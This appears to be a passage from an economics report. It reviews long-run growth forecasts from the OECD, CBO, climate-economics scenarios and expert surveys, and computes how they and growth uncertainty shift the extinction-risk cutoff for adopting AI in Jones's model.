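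Liu and McKibbin (2025) surveyed long-term projections and found general agreement that growth in world income per person will keep slowing. The projections are similar for advanced economies but vary considerably for developing regions. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because most of the studies use the same kind of model and can share the same mistake.

### How the OECD projects growth to 2100

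The OECD's 2025 scenarios cover 139 countries individually and the rest of the world in three groups. Guillemette projects each country's employment from UN population forecasts and employment trends by age and sex. He assumes investment gradually brings the capital stock toward 3.4 times annual output.

The most important part is labor efficiency, which measures how productive workers are after allowing for the capital they use. In simplified form, it grows by

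1 percent + speed × ln(frontier / own level) + momentum − climate damage − cost of cutting emissions

The 1 percent is global technical progress, the same for every country. It is the average growth of labor efficiency in the advanced G20 economies over about 30 years. The next term is catch-up with the United States, which the model treats as the frontier. A country with average institutions closes about 1.3 percent of its gap each year, and the rate ranges from zero to 2.6 percent depending on the rule of law, openness to the world economy and past inflation.

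Momentum is the part of a country's current trend that the other terms don't explain, and it halves about every six years. For example, if a country's labor efficiency is growing 0.3 percentage points faster than the other terms predict, the extra growth falls to 0.15 points after about six years and eventually leaves labor efficiency about 2.6 percent higher.

Between now and 2050, world labor efficiency grows 1.3 percent a year on average. Technical progress adds 1 percentage point and catch-up adds 0.6, while climate damage subtracts 0.1 and momentum subtracts 0.2.

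Momentum matters most for sub-Saharan Africa. The region has grown much more slowly than its distance from the frontier would predict, so its momentum is strongly negative and cancels nearly all of its catch-up growth until 2050. Growth then improves because the negative momentum fades. Guillemette says this assumption treats the causes of slow growth as persistent but not permanent. If they are permanent, the projection is too optimistic for the region and for the many rich countries with negative momentum.

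If growth in world income per person falls in a straight line from 2 to 1.25 percent a year by 2050 and then stays there, income per person in 2100 would be about 2.8 times today's level. It would be about 4.7 times today's level if the 2.07 percent trend that O'Neill and colleagues use continued instead.

### The frontier rate behind the world average

Growth falls from 2 to 1.25 percent mainly because emerging economies get closer to the frontier and have less technology left to adopt. Technical progress stays at 1 percent throughout, so the fall is not a forecast of slower innovation. China alone contributes about 0.9 points of today's 2.9 percent growth in total world output, but is projected to contribute nothing by the late 2050s.

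The 1 percent figure is therefore the relevant one for a model of rich countries. Income per person grows as fast as labor efficiency when capital keeps pace with output and the share of people in work is constant. The OECD thus assumes long-run frontier growth of about half the historical American rate. It used 1.5 percent before 2019 but lowered the rate after a long productivity slowdown in advanced economies.

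The 1 percent rate may be too low for the United States, because it is an average that includes countries such as Italy and Japan, where productivity has grown slowly. American labor efficiency is already growing slightly faster than the OECD's equation predicts. But 1 percent may still be right for the long run if slower growth in other rich countries reflects a shortage of new ideas that will eventually affect the United States too.

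The next table shows what the projections imply for Jones's adoption model, with γ = 2 and an effective discount rate of 2 percent. The cutoffs are this reference's calculations.

| Source of the growth rate | Income per person without AI | Extinction-risk cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| White House | 2.6% for 11 years, then 2% | 4.5% |
| Jones | 2% forever | 4.9% |
| CBO to 2036 | 1.5% for 11 years, then 2% | 5.2% |
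| CBO to 2056, then recovery | 1.4% for 30 years, then 2% | 5.7% |
| CBO to 2056, extended | 1.4% forever | 6.2% |
| OECD, world average | 2% falling to 1.25% by 2050 | 5.9% |
| OECD, frontier | 1% forever | 7.3% |

The gap between the CBO and White House projections is large for a budget, but it changes the cutoff by only 0.7 percentage points because it covers just 11 years. The OECD's assumption about frontier growth matters more because it applies for longer. An analyst who used the OECD's world average for a rich country would get a cutoff of 5.9 percent instead of 7.3 percent, because the world average includes catch-up growth, which isn't possible for countries at the frontier.

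### The OECD's climate variants

The OECD has two scenarios in which energy systems keep changing at their recent pace and the world warms by 2.5 degrees by 2100. They differ only in how much damage the warming does. In the main scenario, damage rises with the square of warming, from 4 percent of world GDP at 2 degrees to 9 percent at 3 degrees. The high-damage scenario uses an earlier version of Bilal and Känzig's estimates, with losses of 19 percent at 2 degrees and 44 percent at 3 degrees.

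| World output lost to climate change | 2025 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | 1.75% | 4% | Nearly 9% |
| High damage | 8% | 17% | 36% |

In both scenarios, the damage lowers the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. It still slows growth between 2025 and 2100, by about 0.1 percentage points a year in the main scenario and about 0.5 in the high-damage scenario. Both start from the same income today, so income in 2100 is about 25 percent lower in the high-damage scenario than in the main one.

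The projected 1.25 percent growth per person already includes the main scenario's damage, so it needs no further deduction for climate change.

In another four scenarios, countries phase out coal by 2050 and cut oil and gas sharply, which limits warming to 1.6 degrees. This lowers output at first, since replacing energy systems is expensive, but avoids climate damage later. *OECD global long-run economic scenarios* stresses that both the costs and the benefits are very uncertain. The table shows when world output overtakes what it would be without the faster transition.

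| Climate damage | Costs of cutting emissions fall slowly | Costs fall quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Median | Not by 2100 | About 2085 |
| High | Mid-2050s | Mid-2040s |

The OECD estimates costs with a model that tends to give higher figures than other models do, partly because it rules out changes in taste, such as a shift toward smaller cars. If costs were lower, output would recover sooner.

### CBO's allowance for generative AI

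In its February outlook, CBO (2026) says that wider use of generative AI will raise productivity growth, offsetting some of the drag from an aging workforce. For this effect, CBO adds 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth in the nonfarm business sector over the coming decade, according to *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026). CBO has not published a figure for later years.

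The business sector is about three quarters of the economy, so the direct effect on GDP growth is less than 0.1 points. Higher productivity also leads firms to invest more, which makes up most of the difference. Dynan and colleagues estimate that 0.5 points of extra TFP growth would raise GDP by about 5 percent after ten years and 16 percent after 30. In proportion, CBO's 0.1 points would raise GDP by about 1 percent after ten years, and by about 3 percent by 2056 if the allowance continued until then.

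The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses a method from Acemoglu that is consistent with an allowance of this size. The gain in TFP depends on the share of economic activity that AI affects and how much AI lowers costs there. If AI lowered costs by 10 percent in a tenth of the economy, TFP would rise by about 1 percent, or about 0.1 percentage points a year over ten years. The boost to growth ends once everyone who can use the tools does so, unless the tools keep improving or spread to other tasks.

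Taking CBO's explicit allowance for AI out of a 2 percent baseline for ten years raises the extinction-risk cutoff by less than 0.1 points. The forecast also includes effects of AI that CBO doesn't label, which are harder to remove. Data centers and computers add to the capital stock, and the White House reports that information processing equipment accounted for essentially all the growth in American equipment investment in 2025. Any gains from AI will also gradually enter the 25-year average of TFP growth. CBO's forecast therefore already includes some AI, and future editions will include more. It is still a suitable baseline if society refuses only transformative AI.

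The OECD's scenarios come closer to excluding AI because their growth equation has no term for it. According to the OECD's *Annex A. Additional methodological information*, users should generally assume that anything not in the model stays as it is today. Current productivity trends may already include a small contribution from AI, but any effect on momentum would mostly fade within two decades.

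Even economists who study larger effects of AI on the budget don't model anything close to transformative AI. Dynan and colleagues add 1 percentage point a year to CBO's projected TFP growth in the most extreme of their four scenarios.

### How accurate have official forecasts been?

CBO (2013) compared its forecasts since the early 1980s with what happened. Its two-year forecasts of output growth had a root mean square error, which gives large misses extra weight, of 1.4 percentage points a year. For its five-year forecasts, the error was 1.2 points. White House and private forecasts were about as accurate. An error of 1.2 points a year leaves output about 6 percent away from the forecast after five years. If growth fell short by that much and then returned to 2 percent, the cutoff would rise from 4.9 to 5.3 percent.

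If booms and recessions were the only source of error, forecasts of average growth should be much more accurate over longer periods, because booms and recessions partly cancel out. With independent errors each year, a typical error of 1.4 percentage points over two years would shrink to 0.9 over five. CBO's actual five-year error was 1.2 points, which suggests that some of its mistakes were about the trend. CBO's current forecast implies similar uncertainty. It estimates a two-thirds chance that growth of GDP before adjusting for inflation will average between 3.7 and 6.0 percent from the end of 2024 to the end of 2026. The range for the period to the end of 2036 is no narrower, at 2.7 to 5.1 percent.

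CBO (2017) found that the agency also tends to overestimate economic trends over the longer term. A method based on past averages can be expected to do this when growth is slowing. If the productivity pickup since 2019 lasts, the same method will produce forecasts that are too low.

The most recent review, CBO (2025), again covers only the first two and five years of each forecast. Almost nobody systematically checks 30-year projections, and few are old enough to check. The available cases suggest that long-run projections can be too optimistic. The OECD estimates that productivity in its member countries would be 10 to 20 percent higher today if the trends before 2007 had continued, so anyone who extended those trends overestimated productivity by that much in less than 20 years. An older OECD projection, *Long-run GDP growth framework and scenarios for the world economy*, had world GDP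 growing about 3.75 percent a year from 2005 to 2050. Given the slowdown the OECD now expects, that average would have required more than 5 percent a year between 2005 and 2025, far more than the world achieved.

Forecasts that assume a government's own policies will succeed deserve extra caution. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers projected growth of roughly 4 percent a year for 2025 to 2028. CRFB, a group that monitors the federal budget, reports in its *Trump CEA Projections Tracker* that the economy grew about 2.5 percent in fiscal year 2025 and 2.2 percent in 2026. CRFB notes that other events also affected growth, so the miss doesn't by itself show that the council misjudged its policies, but it is a reason to give the White House's 3 percent forecast less weight than CBO's.

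## What do climate economists assume for the next three centuries?

Climate economists mostly expect growth to slow. In the most detailed projections, world income per person grows 0.88 percent a year on average between 2020 and 2300, with a 90 percent range of 0.17 to 2.7 percent. By 2300, people would be about 12 times as rich as in 2020 at the central rate, 1.6 times at the bottom of the range and 1,700 times at the top. This uncertainty raises the extinction-risk cutoff in Jones's model, because lasting stagnation would reduce welfare more than unusually fast growth would increase it.

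### Why a ton of carbon needs a 300-year forecast

The social cost of carbon is the damage, in dollars, from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. The US government has used it to judge whether rules such as fuel economy standards are worth their cost. To calculate it, economists run a model of the economy and the climate twice, once with a small extra pulse of emissions, and add up the difference in damage. They need economic projections covering two to three centuries because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for so long (Rennert, Prest and colleagues, 2021, *The Social Cost of Carbon*). These projections are the closest existing match to the horizon of AI risk models, since CBO's projections stop after 30 years and the OECD's stop in 2100.

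Faster growth can raise the social cost of carbon, because a richer world may emit more and has more output to lose. But under the Ramsey rule, faster growth also raises the discount rate on future damage, which lowers the social cost of carbon.

Until recently, the long-run assumptions were crude. The US government's 2021 estimate of the social cost of carbon, $51 a ton, used five scenarios that ended in 2100. Officials treated the scenarios as equally likely and assumed that the growth rates of GDP and population would then fall in a straight line to zero by 2300. The US National Academies pointed out in 2017 that officials had given no reason for the equal weights or the straight-line decline. If income per person were growing 1.5 percent a year in 2100, people under this rule would be 4.5 times as rich in 2300 as in 2100, and growth would then stop.

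*Dynamics of Global Emission Permit Prices and Regional Social Cost of Carbon* (2023) instead follows RICE, a climate-economy model with separate regions. After 2100, US growth per person falls toward 0.33 percent a year, closing 1 percent of the remaining difference each year. If growth were 1.5 percent in 2100, it would be about 0.8 percent in 2200 and 0.5 percent in 2300. Other regions close 0.5 percent of their income gap with the United States each year. The paper assumes the 0.33 percent rate rather than deriving it, but the rate is very close to the 0.3 percent that Jones attributes to population growth.

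### Five scenarios without probabilities

The most widely used growth paths in climate research are the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five stories about the 21st century with matching figures for population and GDP. *Uncertainty Quantification in Portfolio Temperature Alignment* (2024) summarizes the stories. In SSP1, countries protect the environment and reduce inequality. SSP2 continues current trends. In SSP3, nationalism returns and countries invest less in education and technology. In SSP4, inequality widens. In SSP5, countries develop by burning fossil fuels.

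In the original projections from 2017, world income per person grows roughly 0.8 percent a year until 2100 in SSP3, 2 percent in SSP2 and 3 percent in SSP5. If those rates continued forever, the cutoffs in Jones's model with γ = 2 and a discount rate of 2 percent would be 8.0, 4.9 and 3.4 percent. The SSPs leave out climate damage, so an analyst who uses them as a baseline should subtract that damage.

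The growth figures have changed since then. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) cites a 2023 revision by Johannes Koch and Marian Leimbach, whose title refers to "major changes" to these inputs. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) runs all five pathways to 2300, using a separate dataset that extends each country's GDP and population beyond 2100. Kopits and colleagues warn that the results after 2100 depend on the extension method an analyst chooses.

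The SSPs are good for testing whether a conclusion holds in very different futures, but they can't provide a best guess. Their designers did not assign them probabilities and have warned against treating them as a probability distribution. An analyst who averages the five cutoffs assumes that a nationalist world with little growth is exactly as likely as a continuation of current trends.

### A statistical forecast from 113 countries

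Müller and colleagues estimate probabilities from the historical record. Their data cover income per person from 1900 to 2017 in 113 countries with 97 percent of the world's population, although fewer than half of those countries have figures from before 1950. They first remove fluctuations shorter than about 15 years, such as recessions, and then model what remains:

log of a country's income = frontier factor + the country's own gap

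The frontier factor follows average income in the OECD countries and affects every country equally. Its growth rate drifts over many decades but eventually returns to a fixed long-run average. Each country's gap from the frontier also moves toward a common average, though often so slowly that a century of data would hardly show it. The typical gap takes 233 years to move halfway to that average. The model also allows groups of countries to move together, as the former Soviet bloc did, so it doesn't treat the histories of its 113 countries as independent evidence.

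The model's median forecast is frontier growth of 1.9 percent a year over the next 100 years, with a two-thirds chance of a rate between 0.9 and 2.7 percent. The median is close to the historical American trend, even though OECD countries grew only 1.4 percent a year between 1991 and 2017. The model treats most of that slowdown as temporary. Growth was also slow from 1901 to 1930, at 1.2 percent a year, and two faster periods followed.

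This is reasonable if the sources of growth are permanent. But the model doesn't include schooling, employment or research, so its forecast of 1.9 percent is not evidence against the theory that ideas are getting harder to find.

Müller and colleagues also tested how well the model would have forecast growth from 1977, 1987 and 1997. Frontier growth fell within a plausible part of the predicted range each time, but it was below the median forecast in all six comparisons. The periods overlap, so this is closer to one shortfall than to six. For individual countries, the forecasts from 1977 were clearly too optimistic. Over the next 20 years, 57 percent of countries ended up in the lowest quarter of their predicted range, rather than the expected 25 percent. The forecasts from 1987 did much better.

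More than a century of data is not enough to show how much the frontier's average growth rate varies over time. Müller and colleagues therefore had to start from their own judgment, which the data barely changed. Their two-thirds range for growth over the next century narrows to between 1.3 and 2.6 percent if they assume half as much variation, and widens to between 0.5 and 2.9 percent if they assume 50 percent more.

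### Asking economists

Experts can consider factors that a purely statistical model leaves out. *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) compares a survey of economists with a statistical forecast. Its median estimate is that world income per person will grow 2.1 percent a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. This means roughly a two-thirds chance that growth will average between 1.0 and 3.2 percent. As a world rate, the estimate includes catch-up growth.

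ScienceBlog's *We may be underestimating future economic growth, and its potential climate effects* reports that the study surveyed 16 experts. They disagreed widely about both the likely growth rate and how certain anyone can be. The Modeling Uncertainty Project's *Expert Survey on Long-Run Economic Growth* (2015) gives early results from 11 of them. The most pessimistic expected average growth of 0.6 percent and the most optimistic 4.3 percent. One expert's answers implied a standard deviation of 0.17 percentage points for a 90-year forecast, while another's implied more than 2.

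Resources for the Future (RFF), an environmental research institute in Washington, ran a longer survey in 2019 and 2020. It interviewed ten economists for about two hours each and asked how rich the OECD countries would be in 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. For each date, the economists gave a median and four other percentiles, including a level that they thought income had only a 1 in 100 chance of ending up below.

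The survey also tested how well the experts judged their own uncertainty. They answered 11 questions with known answers, such as how fast China grew between 1980 and 2017 and how large CBO's five-year forecast errors had been. An expert scored well if the true answers fell inside their ranges about as often as they should and the ranges weren't needlessly wide. Nine of the ten experts were scored, and Rennert and colleagues gave weight in their main combination only to the six who passed the accuracy threshold. Choosing the weights that produced the best score would have given all the weight to one person, which they rejected as too fragile.

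The test helps detect overconfidence. A good score is much weaker evidence that someone can forecast growth in the 23rd century, because all the answers concerned the recent past.

Most of the experts expected growth to be slower than over the past 100 years, and their combined median was below the statistical model's for all four dates. This gives some support for a slowdown, but it isn't independent support, because the panel included Jones, Gordon, Acemoglu and Pritchett, whose research provides much of the evidence in earlier sections. When the experts explained their low-growth scenarios, they most often named climate change, followed by war, natural disasters and health crises. The survey therefore doesn't show that they expected a slowdown because ideas are getting harder to find.

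Rennert and colleagues excluded one expert's answers because they allowed for events that would end civilization. This makes the results easier to use in a model of AI risk, because such a model should include background catastrophes as a separate probability of death rather than as slow growth.

### Combining the model and the experts

The RFF projections combine the survey with the statistical model. They start from 2,000 equally likely simulated futures from Müller and colleagues' model, each with an income path for every country. The researchers then change the futures' probabilities, but not the income paths, until OECD growth matches a blend of the model's forecast and the experts'.

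If half of the simulated futures have fast growth but the target probability of fast growth is only 20 percent, each fast future gets 0.4 times its original weight and each slow one gets 1.6 times. This makes slow growth more likely while keeping the model's detailed relationships between countries.

The experts' share of the blend rises in a straight line from zero in 2030 to 100 percent in 2200. It is 12 percent in 2050 and 41 percent in 2100. The historical record therefore has more weight than the experts in the decades that matter most at a 2 percent discount rate.

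*Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (Rennert, Errickson and colleagues, 2022) gives the world result to 2300, and Kopits and colleagues describe the projections for the United States. The table compares them with the other forecasts. All rates are averages over the whole period.

| Forecast | Period | Central rate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christensen and colleagues, world | 2010–2100 | 2.1% | 1.0–3.2% (about two thirds) |
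| Müller and colleagues, frontier | Next 50 years | 1.9% | 0.9–2.7% (two thirds) |
| Müller and colleagues, frontier | Next 100 years | 1.9% | 0.9–2.7% (two thirds) |
| Müller and colleagues, world | Next 100 years | 2.0% | 1.1–3.0% (two thirds) |
| RFF, United States | 2030–2100 | About 1.5% | – |
| RFF survey, OECD | 2020–2300 | Below the statistical model | −0.6 to 4.4% (98 percent) |
| RFF, world | 2020–2300 | 0.88% | 0.17–2.7% (90 percent) |

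The RFF world rate looks much lower than the others partly because it covers three centuries. If growth averaged 1.5 percent until 2100, an average of about 0.6 percent over the following two centuries would produce the same 0.88 percent overall. Applying the 280-year average from today gives a cutoff of 7.7 percent. Growth of 1.5 percent until 2100 and 0.6 percent afterwards gives a cutoff of 6.1 percent, although income in 2300 is the same.

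The American path is the better choice for a model of a rich country. Growth of about 1.5 percent a year until 2100 gives a cutoff of 5.9 percent if that growth continues forever and 6.4 percent if it stops in 2100. In the RFF projections, growth declines after 2100, so the cutoff should lie between those two figures, before any allowance for uncertainty.

The projections also leave out the link between population and income growth, which is central to semi-endogenous growth theory. Rennert and colleagues drew the two independently, so a world whose population has fallen to 3 billion by 2300 is as likely to have fast growth as a world of 20 billion, despite having far fewer researchers. Their median population peaks at 11 billion around 2130 and falls to 7.3 billion in 2300. These population figures are older and higher than the latest central projections from the UN and IIASA. If the theory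 is right, both problems make the projections for the 22nd and 23rd centuries too optimistic, unless the experts had already allowed for fewer researchers.

The RFF forecasts mostly exclude climate damage. RFF asked the experts to imagine growth without further climate change or new climate policy. Two of the ten changed their answers, usually only slightly, and several said they couldn't separate climate change from everything else in their forecasts.

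### Did the experts count AI?

The experts cited rapid technological progress most often as a reason for high growth, ahead of regional cooperation and medical advances. Some of them may well have been thinking of AI. The panel included Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who studies digital technology, and Acemoglu and Jones, who have written about automation. But AI doesn't appear in the survey's published questions, and RFF doesn't reveal who gave which answer. All the interviews took place before ChatGPT came out.

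The RFF projections almost entirely exclude the rapid growth that transformative AI might cause. The experts considered average growth above 4 percent over such long periods highly unlikely. The researchers then capped the most extreme simulated paths, using the fastest growth that any country has sustained. Over 50 years, that record is 7 percent a year, set between 1958 and 2008 by Equatorial Guinea, which started from a low income and found oil. The cap therefore rules out growth of 10 percent a year for 50 years, which Jones assumes with AI.

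Their upper range could still include a smaller AI boom. Suppose a forecast gives a 10 percent chance of AI-driven growth of 4 percent a year and a 90 percent chance of 1.5 percent growth. Removing the AI boom raises the cutoff only from 5.6 to 5.9 percent, because very fast growth adds little value at a curvature of γ = 2.

### What uncertainty does to the cutoff

Jones's model uses a single growth rate, but all of these forecasts are ranges. If growth without AI is equally likely to be zero or 4 percent a year forever, the average is 2 percent. With γ = 2 and a discount rate of 2 percent, certain growth of 2 percent gives a cutoff of 4.9 percent, but the uncertain future gives a cutoff of 7.3 percent, the same as certain growth of 1 percent.

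Welfare is 325 units if incomes grow steadily at 2 percent a year. It falls by 25 units if incomes never grow, but rises by only 8.3 if they grow at 4 percent, because extra income adds less to welfare as people get richer. An even chance of zero or 4 percent growth is therefore worth 316.7 units, the same as certain growth of 1 percent.

In general, for γ = 2, the certain growth rate g* that is worth as much as an uncertain one satisfies

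1/(D + g*) = average of 1/(D + g)

In the example, the right-hand side is the average of 50 and 16.7, or 33.3, so D + g* is 3 percent and g* is 1 percent. If the AI would bring 10 percent growth in either case, the cutoff is the average of 12.2 and 2.4 percent, the cutoffs for the two possible growth rates.

The next table applies this to the forecasts, assuming each average rate lasts forever. For Müller and colleagues and for Christensen and colleagues, it gives the two ends of the two-thirds range equal weight. For the RFF world projection, it uses a standard shortcut that weights the median at 63 percent and each end of the 90 percent range at 18.5 percent. The cutoffs are this report's calculations.

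| Growth without AI | Average growth | Cutoff if the average were certain | Cutoff with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero or 4 percent | 2.0% | 4.9% | 7.3% |
| 1 or 3 percent | 2.0% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Müller and colleagues, frontier | 1.8% | 5.2% | 5.7% |
| Christensen and colleagues, world | 2.1% | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| RFF, world | 1.1% | 7.0% | 7.6% |

With realistic ranges, uncertainty adds about half a percentage point to the cutoff, much less than in the extreme example. That is still as much as lowering a growth rate known with certainty from 2 to about 1.7 percent would add. The RFF average is higher than the median of 0.88 percent because the range extends much further above the median than below it. If an analyst starts from the median, uncertainty hardly changes the cutoff, because the chance of much faster growth offsets the chance of stagnation.

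The curvature of the utility function determines how much uncertainty about growth matters. With logarithmic utility, welfare is linear in the growth rate, so only the average rate matters. The gamble between zero and 4 percent growth raises the cutoff from 1.9 to 3.9 percent when γ = 3.

The uncertainty also has to last to affect the cutoff. If a coin toss set each year's growth at either zero or 4 percent, good and bad years would mostly offset each other, and the result would be worth as much as certain growth of 1.98 percent. The cutoff therefore depends on decades-long changes in the growth rate, not on booms and recessions. Müller and colleagues couldn't learn from their data how large those changes tend to be.

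### Why discount rates fall over time

Climate economists already use the same reasoning to justify discounting the distant future at lower rates. Under the Ramsey rule, with time preference of 2 percent and γ = 2, the discount rate on an extra dollar is 2 percent if incomes don't grow and 10 percent if they grow 4 percent a year. If the two growth rates are equally likely, the right discount rate for the very near future is the average, 6 percent.

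For later dates, one has to average the value of a dollar instead of the discount rates. After 100 years of 4 percent growth, people are 55 times richer, and an extra dollar is worth only about one three-thousandth as much to them as it would be without growth. Nearly all of the dollar's expected value therefore comes from the possibility that incomes have stagnated, in which case the right discount rate is 2 percent. The single rate that gives the correct average value starts at 6 percent for the near future and falls to 4.3 percent for a horizon of 25 years, 2.7 percent for 100 years and 2.2 percent for 300 years.

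Rennert and colleagues (2022) apply this by calculating a separate discount rate for each of 10,000 simulated futures, using that future's own growth. Their preferred settings, a time preference of 0.2 percent and a curvature of 1.24, give a near-term discount rate of about 2 percent and a social cost of carbon of $185 a ton. With settings that give a near-term rate of 3 percent, the social cost of carbon is $80 a ton.

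An analyst shouldn't use these falling rates as the effective discount rate D in Jones's model, because that would repeat the double counting described earlier for the Ramsey rate. Averaging welfare over the possible growth paths already accounts for uncertain growth.
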